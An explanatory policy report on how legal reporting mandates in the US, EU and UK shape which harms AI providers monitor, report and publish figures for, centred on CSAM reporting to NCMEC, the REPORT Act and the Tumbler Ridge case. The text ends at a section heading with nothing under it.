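# How Legal Reporting Mandates Shape Which Harms AI Providers Watch For

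## What are AI providers required by law to report?

AI providers are companies that run AI models as a service, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini. They store much of what users type and what the models return, and they can search those records for signs of crime, danger or misuse. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have reporting mandates, which are laws that require providers to tell an authority about some of what they find. Other laws forbid providers to serve certain people, or require them to take material down when somebody complains. For many other harms, including threats of violence in the US, providers decide for themselves what to look for and whom to tell.

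It is harder to tell whether the mandates also shape what providers watch for, because outsiders see reports and statistics far more often than the monitoring that produced them.

### From a conversation to a statistic

In June 2025 a user in British Columbia described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's automated review system flagged the messages. At this detection stage, providers commonly use a classifier, a model trained to estimate whether a text, image or conversation belongs to a given category. To find images already known to be illegal, they use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of the known images.

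About a dozen employees then reviewed the flagged messages, according to Van Dort in *Closing the Reporting Gap*. Some of them urged the company to alert the Canadian police, Giansante reports in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because its internal rules called for signs of "credible and imminent planning" and it judged that the messages fell short. The fourth stage, a report to an authority, did not happen until February 2026, after the user had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI did not break Canadian law by staying silent, and Van Dort concludes that it would not have broken American law either.

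The case would also have left little trace in published figures. US law requires one relevant count. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702*, an annotated copy of the statute, explains that the Attorney General must tell two congressional committees each year how many accounts the Department of Justice received voluntary emergency disclosures from. That total would not have included a warning from OpenAI to the Canadian police or to an American sheriff.

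In a later case, Anthropic did report a user to the authorities. A woman in Florida wrote to Claude in September 2026 that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and police arrested her on a written-threats charge after the company's report. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) calls this proactive referral, meaning that a company reports a user without being asked by any authority. The paper separates detection, review and referral because each changes who sees the conversation or how it is used. At detection, the company starts processing the conversation to find risks. At review, a person reads it. At referral, it leaves the company, perhaps with account details, and prosecutors may then use it to punish the user as well as to prevent harm.

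A law can require a provider to scan, refuse a customer, report, or publish a count, and it can require any one of these without requiring the others.

### Six kinds of duty

A duty to *report on knowledge* begins when a company learns of a particular thing. The main example is the US statute on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A provider that actually knows of such material must notify a nonprofit clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and NCMEC then alerts the police. The statute does not require anyone to search for CSAM. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

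Sanctions law prohibits US companies from serving the people and places on the government's sanctions lists. Civil liability is strict, so a company is liable even if it did not know who the customer was. The penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction or a fixed statutory sum, whichever is greater. A company's main duty is to turn the customer away, but it must also report frozen property and rejected transactions to the Treasury's sanctions office.

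*Removal on notice* starts when someone outside the company complains. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 introduces a 48-hour deadline for taking down intimate images and makes individuals criminally liable for failing to comply, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Under US copyright law, a host that ignores a rights holder's valid notice loses a legal protection and may have to pay damages. In both cases the complainant notifies the company, and no authority has to be told.

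*Safety incident reports* concern the model more than its user. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

Laws that require *publication of figures or protocols* apply to services of a certain size or type. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that no chatbot had been designated before and that OpenAI had until the end of November 2026 to comply. Designated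 companies must regularly publish transparency reports with figures on their enforcement, and a breach can cost up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Other laws require a written procedure instead of figures. California, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to publish their protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured users sue.

A general *duty of care* has the broadest trigger: foreseeable risk. The UK's Online Safety Act comes closest to imposing one. Providers within its scope must assess the risk of illegal content on their service and take steps to reduce it. The regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from them and fine them up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Even this duty includes a list of "priority" offences that require special attention. Self-harm content was added to the list on 8 January 2026, according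 to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*.

Which of these duties apply to a given chatbot depends heavily on the type of service each statute was written for, and most were written for older services. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the live internet or let users share content with one another, but not standalone chatbots that do neither, as the UK government acknowledges in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom could therefore investigate the social network X over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Ministers opened a consultation on the gap on 8 December 2026 and plan regulations for 2027.

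The UK's mandate on child abuse has a similar gap. Since 7 April 2026, services where users share content have had to report any child sexual exploitation and abuse they detect to the National Crime Agency, unless they already report it to a foreign equivalent such as NCMEC. The rules for search services will start later, according to Ofcom's *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content*. A chatbot covered by the Act only because it searches the web therefore has no such duty yet. In the EU, the new duties on ChatGPT apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes these as only a fraction of ChatGPT's users.

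### What the law permits without requiring

The law permits some disclosures without requiring them, which matters a great deal for threats of violence. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store electronic communications from disclosing their contents. Under one exception, in the U.S. Code (2010), a provider may disclose contents to a government body if it honestly believes that somebody is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency requires telling the authorities at once. The Act does not punish a provider that holds this belief and doesn't report it. Because the test is the provider's own belief, the company decides in practice what counts as an emergency.

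Another exception covers contents that a provider came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. It fits AI monitoring poorly because it is hard to call a discovery inadvertent when the company built a classifier to find such messages.

No court has settled whether the Act applies to chatbots. It protects users of an "electronic communication service", which lets people send and receive messages, and of a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for the public. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that chatbots fit. A prompt travels from a user's device to a company's server much as a search query does, and courts have for two decades treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even when no human receives it. Pfefferkorn also points to a federal agent's application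 for a warrant against OpenAI, which cited the Act, but concedes that the agent may have pasted in a template. Practitioners on the panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought that many chatbots probably qualify. But Donovan Estrada's survey of the case law in Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision on whether a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication.

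Whether the Act applies to chatbots would affect a provider's freedom to report more than its duty to do so. If it applies, a provider may volunteer a conversation to the police only under one of the Act's exceptions. If it does not, the Act does not restrict that disclosure, and the company's own privacy policy matters more. Either way, the Act does not require the provider to refer anyone. However, the CSAM statute defines "provider" by the same two types of service, so a ruling that chatbots are neither would also cast doubt on whether its reporting mandate covers them.

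American law leaves providers free to search and regulates what they may hand over, whereas EU privacy law restricts the scanning of private messages itself. An interim EU regulation adopted in July 2026 lets messaging services scan voluntarily for CSAM until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that end-to-end encrypted apps remain exempt. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that negotiators were still arguing in late November over how far a permanent version should reach.

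### Monitored, reported, published

The thesis to be tested is that AI providers look hardest for the harms that a law makes them report or forbids them to assist, and look less, or not at all, for the rest. Laws could have this effect because the risk of fines justifies a budget for detection, and because a mandate usually brings with it a definition of the harm, a form to fill in and somebody to receive it.

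There is also reason to doubt the thesis, because a duty that depends on actual knowledge requires nothing of a company that never looks, and so on its own could discourage looking. Strict liability creates the opposite incentive, since ignorance is no defence. Express duties to look are rare and recent. Ofcom finalised one in November 2026 that would require large platforms to proactively detect CSAM in content that users share publicly. It would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). The Tumbler Ridge case also counts against the thesis in its simplest form, because OpenAI was monitoring for violence, and paying people to read the results, when no law required a report. However, it did not make a referral. This is only one case, but it suggests that a mandate may matter more at the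 fourth stage than at the first.

Testing whether reporting mandates shape which harms providers watch for requires separate measures of what a provider monitors, what it reports to an authority and what it publishes. A provider can monitor a harm without reporting it. Ofcom says that before the UK's mandate, some services were removing child abuse content without law enforcement ever learning of it. A rise in reports can come from better detection, more users or a lower threshold for filing. A bigger problem for this test is that a mandate tends to generate numbers, and a harm with numbers looks more closely monitored than one without, even where the monitoring is the same.

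A harm can therefore be neglected in two ways. It is unmonitored if a provider runs no dedicated detection for it, and uncounted if no regular public figure exists for it, whether or not anyone monitors it. Threats of violence in chatbot conversations are monitored, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, but largely uncounted. Christakis (2026), whose work Cheon and colleagues cite, found that providers mostly do not disclose the criteria, volumes and error rates of their police referrals. Copyright infringement can be counted but unmonitored, because a company can publish the number of complaints it received without ever having searched for infringements. Outsiders can establish that a harm is uncounted by looking for the figure, but to establish that it is unmonitored they generally need the company's word, a leak or a court case.

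### The duties in December 2026

Article 18 of the DSA, listed in the table, requires hosting services of any size to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Van Dort describes it as a rule for large platforms. It is still unsettled whether a private chatbot conversation counts as "hosted" under the article.

| Harm | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
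|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Report to NCMEC on actual knowledge; no duty to search | Voluntary scanning of messages allowed until April 2028; Article 18 for hosting services | Report detected content to the National Crime Agency or an equivalent; search services not yet included, per Ofcom |
| Dealings with sanctioned people | Prohibited; strict civil liability | Prohibited; a defence for companies with no reason to suspect | Prohibited; strict civil liability |
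| Threats of violence | No duty to report; emergency disclosure permitted | Article 18 for hosting services | No specific duty to report; risk duties for chatbots in scope |
| Suicide and self-harm | No federal reporting duty; California requires a published protocol from companion chatbots | Risk assessment and mitigation for ChatGPT's search function | Encouraging or assisting suicide was already a priority offence; self-harm content became one in January 2026, per Digital Policy Alert; both apply to chatbots in scope |
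| Intimate images shared without consent | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request, for platforms that host users' content | Hosting services must act on notices | 48-hour removal, with personal criminal liability, per Osborne Clarke |
| Copyright infringement | Removal on notice, as a condition of the legal shield | Hosting services must act on notices | Removal on knowledge, as a condition of the hosting defence |
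| Dangerous behaviour by AI systems | California: incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office | No dedicated reporting statute |

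## Why do AI providers look for child sexual abuse material?

US law requires companies to report CSAM only when they actually know about it, so a company that never searched would rarely have anything to report. Companies search anyway, including Google, which stores users' files as well as running Gemini. Google sent 547,875 reports to NCMEC in 2020, according to *United States v. Johnson* (2026), a federal appeals ruling by the D.C. Circuit on a man Google had reported. The judges described the searching as voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic now search and report too.

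Providers seem to search for child sexual abuse material because hosting it threatens their business and finding it is unusually cheap. The law helped make finding it cheap, though mostly through provisions other than the reporting duty itself.

### What the statute requires

AI providers file reports as if the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* covered chatbots, although no court has settled whether it does. The statute requires a provider to report "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains actual knowledge of facts that point to an "apparent violation" of certain laws. Most of these laws prohibit producing, distributing, receiving or possessing child sexual abuse images. The *REPORT Act* (2024) added child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and reports of both have since risen steeply. The statute also allows, but does not require, providers to report signs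 that somebody is planning a CSAM offence.

The law requires little information in a report. The provider must give NCMEC its own contact details and the facts it has found. It has "sole discretion" over whether to add the user's name, IP address or location, the image, or the surrounding conversation. After filing, it must preserve what it sent for a year. Until 2024, the period was 90 days. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) cites Stanford research that found police struggled to pursue cases in that time.

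The government can fine a provider only for a "knowing and willful" failure to report. For providers with fewer than 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine is $600,000 for a first failure and $850,000 for any later one. Larger providers face somewhat higher maximums. Before the REPORT Act, the maximums for all providers were $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for any later one.

Reporting also carries legal risk, because a mistaken report can put an innocent person under investigation. The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* bars civil claims and criminal charges over a provider's reports, unless the provider acted with intentional misconduct, malice or recklessness. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* (2025), describes how the two companies reported a man named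 Lawshe over two images that were not CSAM. He got the resulting charges dropped and sued. A federal court in Florida sided with the companies over the first image, because its hash match was tagged "apparent CSAM", but let the claims over the second go ahead.

A year later, in *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit read the word "apparent" broadly, saying in a footnote that it includes images that may or may not be CSAM but look like it. In *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen welcomed the footnote, arguing that limiting immunity to obvious cases would discourage companies from reporting doubtful ones. The ruling does not bind courts in Florida.

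### Why Congress left searching voluntary

The clause that frees providers from any duty to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" appears under the heading "Protection of Privacy", but a compulsory search could also make the evidence unusable in court. The Fourth Amendment, which generally requires a warrant for a search, binds the government and anyone acting as its agent, but not a company that searches its own servers for its own reasons. If Congress ordered every provider to scan every upload, a defendant could argue that the provider had become the government's agent and had searched without a warrant. Judges can exclude evidence from an unlawful search, including whatever the police found by following it up, so an order to search might undo the prosecutions that Congress wanted.

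The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how close the system already comes to this line. AOL's filter had stopped an email because one of its four attached images matched a known one. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst went further than the filter by opening the email and viewing the other three attachments as well. NCMEC is a private nonprofit, but the court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that it was a governmental entity. Providers had to report to NCMEC and nobody else, and they had to preserve the evidence once NCMEC confirmed receiving a report. NCMEC could also knowingly receive and view images that would expose a private citizen to prosecution, and as much as 75 percent of its budget came from the federal government.

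Because a governmental body receives the reports, a prosecution depends even more on the provider having searched voluntarily. Courts have mostly accepted that providers do. In 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that federal statutes may encourage Google's searches without making Google an agent of the government, as Courthouse News reported. Another Wisconsin defendant, whose file Snapchat's software had flagged, petitioned the US Supreme Court in April 2026 in *Gasper v. Wisconsin*. In a brief on that petition, the Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability (2026) argued that the government "coerced" the provider's report through its mandate. That argument concerns the duty to report, which providers cannot refuse, and it would be much stronger against a duty to search.

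Appeals courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a matched file that no employee has viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits do not require one, and the Eleventh Circuit joined them in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). They reason that someone at the company once viewed an identical file, and the match only repeats that person's finding. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant. In *Lowers*, Google had matched 156 files and its staff had opened 31. A detective opened at least three of the others, and the Fourth Circuit held that her search was unlawful. It still upheld the conviction, because the evidence supporting it came to light months later through other steps. The D.C. Circuit left the question open because Google's video tool also flags altered copies and nobody could say whether a Google employee had ever seen the same file.

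So a provider that wants its reports to be useful to police everywhere has a reason to have a person review each match before reporting it. Human review makes searching for this material more expensive, but it still costs far less than searching for most other harms.

### What makes the search cheap

The Fourth Circuit observed that users would probably abandon Google's services if they became known as a haven for CSAM, and the Eleventh Circuit mentioned legal as well as reputational risks. These motives are real, but they also apply to fraud and violent threats. CSAM differs from those harms because machines can easily find much of it.

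In hash matching, a file's fingerprint is its hash, a short string of characters that an algorithm computes from the file. With an exact method, any change to the picture changes the hash. The Eleventh Circuit quoted an estimate that the chance of two different files sharing a hash is less than one in a billion. Other tools can match files despite some alteration. Google's CSAI Match, for example, can find a known clip inside a longer, otherwise innocent video.

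A company can get the list from NCMEC instead of building its own. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC can do this work because Congress lets it receive and study the files, as the Tenth Circuit pointed out, and because the reporting mandate brings it a constant supply of them.

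Old lists of known abuse files remain useful because offenders share the same files for years. In 2025, companies reported 29.4 million images, 48% of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 28% of them unique. Abuse imagery of one child has circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC.

Child sexual abuse material is also more clearly defined in law than most harmful content. An image of a child's abuse is generally illegal regardless of who uploads it or what they say about it, whereas whether a message about a shooting is a threat depends on who wrote it and whether they meant it. Reviewers can still be unsure of a person's age, but they rarely need to determine what the user intended. They also have one place to report what they find.

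Participation is nevertheless uneven. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC's CyberTipline, but just over 300 submitted reports in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of companies' reports. Some of the others may store no images or have had nothing to report, and some of the 78 companies on the hash list may report very little. But the same reporting duty covers every US provider, and if that duty were the reason companies search, one would expect many more of them to submit reports.

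### Where AI providers search

An AI company can look for this material in more places than a file host can. It can check what users upload and type, what the model returns, and the data it trained the model on.

User uploads are the most similar to traditional file storage, so the detection tools developed for file storage still work. Anthropic compares uploaded images with lists of known CSAM, according to *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025), and has since added a classifier for images that aren't on any list. It does this on its own services. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms do their own screening, so Anthropic's published figures probably omit much of what those companies find.

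Hashes are of little use for checking prompts and outputs because newly written text has no earlier copy to match. Anthropic instead runs classifiers on both users' prompts and Claude's responses. Depending on the result, it may alter the request, warn the user, or suspend or ban the account. Anthropic updated its classifiers using advice from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, on the signs of grooming. In May 2025, Claude could produce only text, so it could not generate abuse images. A company that runs an image generator has to check the generated images as well as those users upload.

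AI providers have checked their training data less consistently. According to the same document, Anthropic was still setting up hash matching for its training data with outside partners, and had begun to apply a general filter for sexual images to pictures gathered from the web. Senator Cornyn's office, promoting a bill on the subject, says that many companies do not screen their training data for harmful content because the datasets are large and screening them takes a lot of computing power. Amazon did screen its training data, and filed more than a million reports about it in 2025.

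### What the counts show

OpenAI filed 947 reports with NCMEC in the first half of 2024. It counted 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, a further rise of 69%.

These are counts of reports, and OpenAI warns that it may file several about one user or image, as well as supplementary reports on the worst cases. More users, more image uploads, better detection and more abuse would all raise the total, which doesn't show how much each contributed. The mandate is unlikely to be the main cause, because the present statute dates from 2008 and the duty to report images stayed the same throughout, although Congress raised the fines in May 2024. OpenAI's reports contain, on average, almost exactly one piece of content each, which suggests that most are about files and few are about conversations alone.

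Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) is more informative, because it divides the total by how the company found the material.

| Anthropic's reports to NCMEC, January–June 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hash match with known CSAM | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new CSAM | 2,018 | 13% |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor | 193 | 1% |
| In the total but in no category | 254 | 2% |
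| Total | 15,079 | 100% |

About five in six reports therefore concern a file that somebody had identified as CSAM before it reached Claude. That is a high share for a company whose main product is conversation. Grooming and trafficking may be rare on Claude, where users are talking to a model and not to children, or Anthropic's tools may be much worse at finding them than at finding known files. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because a count of reports does not include what the tools missed.

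The middle row shows how much a count depends on the detection tool. In May 2025, Anthropic was not running a classifier for new CSAM and was still looking for suitable technology. Its published figure at that time was 859 images from nearly a year of monitoring, all found by hash matching. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 2,018 reports using a classifier that no law had required it to add. A provider that used only hash matching would have made none of those reports and still complied with the statute.

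Generative AI makes that gap more serious because image generators produce files that are not on any list. Excluding Amazon's reports, more than 182,000 of the reports NCMEC received in 2025 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC has classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM since 2023. Once its analysts have reviewed such a file, hash matching can find copies, but someone has to detect the original another way.

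### Text, synthetic images and fiction

The mandate fits chatbots least well where there is no image. US law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so providers have no duty to report a sexual story about an invented child. They also have no duty to report role-play in which the model plays a child, unless the user is trying to reach a real one. Obscenity law might apply to some of this writing, but the reporting statute does not list it. Providers can still forbid such uses. Anthropic bans any use of Claude to further sexual harm to children, and its classifiers can detect text that breaks this rule. If Anthropic then closes the account without reporting it, the case is counted in the half-year total of 11.4 million banned accounts, and the page that gives this total does not break it down by reason.

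Text about a real child is harder to classify. If a user asks a chatbot how to persuade a 13-year-old they are messaging to send sexual pictures, that looks like enticement, and the provider must report it. If the user says only that they intend to make such pictures one day, the provider may report it but does not have to. If the user confesses to having abused a child, and mentions no images, trafficking or enticement, none of the listed offences seems to apply, even though a child may be in danger. To report it, the provider would have to rely on the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception. Anthropic's third category includes "imminent risk to a minor", so the company apparently reports some cases that the mandate does not strictly cover.

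Requests that a model refuses are another uncertain case. Attempting to obtain or produce CSAM is a federal crime, but a typed request that yields nothing is weak evidence of an attempt. Providers do report some of these requests, since NCMEC's figure includes people who only tried to generate images. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks US states to clarify when an attempt is a crime and to make sure their CSAM laws cover AI-generated material.

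In 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography that involved no real child. Congress responded the following year with a narrower definition, which covers computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer could not tell from images of a real child. Separate wording covers pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Photorealistic AI images will usually meet the narrower definition, but cartoons will not. A different federal statute prohibits obscene drawings of this kind, but the reporting mandate does not list that statute, so providers need not report the drawings they find.

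A reviewer often cannot tell whether the child in a realistic image exists. The Fourth Circuit's reading of "apparent" suggests that the provider should report the image anyway. NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" box for such reports. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* criticizes this because the same tick can mean a retouched copy of a known abuse image, a real child's photograph altered by a "nudify" app, or an image of an imaginary child. The police have a victim to find in all but the last case.

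### The legal limits on testing models

A company would normally test whether its image generator will produce CSAM by prompting it with the tricks that offenders use, which AI developers call red teaming. With CSAM, a successful test creates an illegal image, which the tester then knowingly possesses. The immunity in the reporting statute covers a company that reports and preserves what it has found, but not one that made the image itself, even to prevent others from doing so.

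Mithani found in September 2025 that no federal law protected tests of AI models for child sexual abuse material. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whose research had recommended a safe harbour, told her that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such restraint. Few companies discuss this testing in public. Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts test its models for child exploitation, but a model that writes only text poses less of a legal problem than one that makes pictures.

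The law makes it dangerous for developers to test directly whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, so they have tried to infer this from the model's separate abilities. Thorn suggests that a model able to draw a child and to draw a naked adult can probably combine the two, so a tester need not ask for the combination. Removing one of the two from the training data may not make a model safe. In preliminary results from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, a model could still draw a child wearing glasses after her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children. If filtering leaves that ability in place, developers have a stronger need to test directly.

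The same restrictions slow the development of detection tools. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when one of its models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners with authority to store and review CSAM. Hash lists don't need this feedback, which may partly explain why hash matching is much more widespread than classifiers for new material, although nobody has measured this.

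The main danger of a safe harbour is that an offender could pose as a safety tester, so Pfefferkorn proposes limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. Arkansas already exempts adversarial testing from its state law, and OpenAI asks other states in its blueprint to protect good-faith prevention work, but a state exemption doesn't protect testers from the stricter federal law. The Department of Justice could promise not to prosecute them, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but it could withdraw that promise at any time.

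Congress has since worked mostly on related problems. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for the police (congress.wiki, 2026, reproducing the Senate record of May 2026). The training-data bill from Senators Cornyn and Kim would protect companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. That would help developers clean their data, but not find out what the finished model can still produce. In June 2026 two other senators moved to attach the STOP CSAM Act to the annual defence bill, MLex reported in *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026). The act would let victims sue companies that host CSAM. This would give providers a stronger reason to search their users' files, but testing their own models would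 remain as risky as before.

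## Do platforms find more of a harm once the law names it?

The US duty to report images of child abuse has barely changed since 2008, so evidence of what happens when a law first names a harm has to come from other laws. Congress added two crimes to the reporting list in 2024. The EU withdrew its permission to scan private messages in 2020 and again in 2026. Laws on copyright, hate speech, terrorist content and sex trafficking have longer histories.

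Reports of the two newly listed crimes rose after Congress acted, but it is less clear that companies searched harder for them. The largest real change in the American figures came from one company's decision to encrypt its messages.

### Two crimes added to the list

The REPORT Act, which became law on 7 May 2024, required providers to report online enticement and child sex trafficking. Online enticement means communicating with someone believed to be a child in order to commit a sexual offence or an abduction. It includes sextortion, in which an offender threatens to share a child's sexual images. Some providers had reported these crimes voluntarily, so figures exist from before the Act. The figures up to 2024 come from *The World Wild Web*, testimony to Congress by NCMEC's chief legal officer (Souras, 2025), and the 2025 figure comes from NCMEC's annual report.

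| Year | Enticement reports | Change on previous year | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 44,000 | – | No |
| 2022 | 80,000 | +82% | No |
| 2023 | 186,000 | +133% | No |
| 2024 | 546,000 | +194% | From 7 May |
| 2025 | 1.4 million | +158% | Yes |

Reports were growing well before the Act required anyone to file them. They rose 4.2-fold between 2021 and 2023, and 7.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. If the earlier pace had continued, NCMEC would have received about 790,000 reports in 2025, some 600,000 fewer than it did. Projecting from 2023's growth alone reduces the gap to about 400,000. Neither projection is reliable, because reports cannot keep doubling every year. If growth would have slowed without the Act, then the Act added more reports than these estimates suggest.

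The timing of the rise is not clear evidence that the Act caused it either. NCMEC's half-year counts, released in September 2025, include about 293,000 enticement reports for January to June 2024. That leaves about 253,000 for the second half of the year, when the Act was fully in force. The big rise came in 2025. Companies may have needed the time to build tools and write procedures, since NCMEC did not publish its compliance guidelines until October 2024, but the delayed rise could also have another cause.

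Trafficking reports fit the thesis better. NCMEC counted about 17,400 in 2023 and 26,800 in 2024, and the 323% rise it announced for 2025 implies roughly 113,000. About 6,000 of the 2024 reports arrived in the first half of the year and nearly 21,000 in the second, so reports more than tripled as soon as the duty applied, after a period without growth. Trafficking itself is unlikely to have tripled in the same months, and NCMEC describes the new figures as "a more realistic reflection" of a crime that companies had underreported.

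The Act raised the fines for failing to report CSAM but did not change the duty to report it. CSAM reports did not grow, as they should have if heavier fines alone made companies search harder. Excluding enticement, the CyberTipline received about 20 million reports in both 2024 and 2025, most of them about CSAM. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's check of its AI training data, and without those the total fell by about 6%. Naming a crime therefore seems to have mattered more than raising the fine, although the comparison is imperfect because encryption was reducing CSAM reports over the same period.

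### More crime, better tools or different labels

Some of the rise in enticement reports may reflect more abuse. Victims have no legal duty to report, yet the number of reports that came directly from them more than doubled in 2025, to over 5,700, though greater awareness of the CyberTipline could also explain that increase. The best-known recent wave of such abuse is financial sextortion, in which offenders demand money from children. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of it a day in 2025, or about 50,000 in the year. That was up 37%, but the increase accounts for less than 2% of the growth in enticement reports.

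Companies may also have changed how they label reports. The CyberTipline had categories for both crimes before the Act, so the rise did not come from adding a new category to the form. But if a man sends a child sexual images and asks for some in return, a company could reasonably file the case under CSAM or enticement. Once enticement became its own legal category, staff may have chosen it more often. Half a million reports could have moved from CSAM to enticement while reducing the CSAM total by less than 3%, so such a shift would be hard to see in the yearly totals.

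It is harder to show that detection has improved, and in the Act's first year NCMEC mostly complained that it had not. Ten months after the Act passed, NCMEC's chief executive told the Senate in *Ending the Scourge* (DeLaune, 2025) that many platforms "do not detect these cases at all" and that others reported them long after the harm was done.

The clearest sign of a change is in reports about violent online groups that coerce children into hurting themselves or abusing other children. The CyberTipline received more than 1,300 of these reports in 2024, and members of the public filed 69% of them. According to DeLaune, most came from parents or carers, who typically learned of the abuse only after the child had self-harmed or attempted suicide. In 2025 there were more than 3,000 reports, and NCMEC credits the rise largely to better reporting by companies. So platforms began to report cases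 that families had been noticing first. But the FBI's public warning about the groups in March 2025 may have prompted companies as much as the Act did.

A category can also grow faster than enticement without any change in its legal status. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Nearly three quarters of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's search of its training data. One company's decision to look somewhere new thus added more reports than all companies together added for enticement.

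At Anthropic, two years after the Act, the newly listed crimes still accounted for no more than about 1% of reports.

### How bundling distorts the total

Reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline fell 43%, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, the year Congress extended the reporting duty through the REPORT Act. Judging the Act by these totals would suggest that it had failed badly.

More than half of that fall came from a new way of counting. When an abusive image or video goes viral, thousands of users may share it within days, often as a supposed joke or out of outrage. Platforms used to file a separate report for each incident. Since March 2024, NCMEC has let large platforms "bundle" the incidents from one viral event into fewer reports, which still list every user and incident. When Souras testified in March 2025, Meta was the only company doing this, but it had historically filed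 the most reports.

NCMEC also counted each bundled incident separately, which gave a total of 29.2 million for 2024. Bundling therefore explains 8.7 million of the apparent fall. The other 7 million were incidents that companies had stopped reporting.

Souras attributed the missing 7 million to three factors. Meta stopped reporting some images that broke its own rules but were not illegal, which removed 200,000 reports at most. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each filed at least 20% fewer reports than the year before, and NCMEC did not know why. The largest factor by far was probably end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading messages in transit. Meta made it the default in Facebook Messenger between December 2023 and the summer of 2024. After adjusting for bundling and the change in Meta's criteria, NCMEC found that Facebook had reported about 6.9 million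 fewer incidents.

Souras told Congress that the decline showed many platforms "failing to meet their obligations". At least for encryption, that claim goes further than the statute, which allows a company to design a service in which it learns very little. The REPORT Act added to the list of things companies must report but did not change this. In the Act's first year, enticement reports grew by 360,000, while Facebook's reports fell by nearly twenty times that number.

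The bundling also means that the 2025 total of 21.3 million reports can be roughly compared with the 2024 total, which reflects ten months of bundling, but not with the total for any earlier year.

### When the EU withdrew permission to scan

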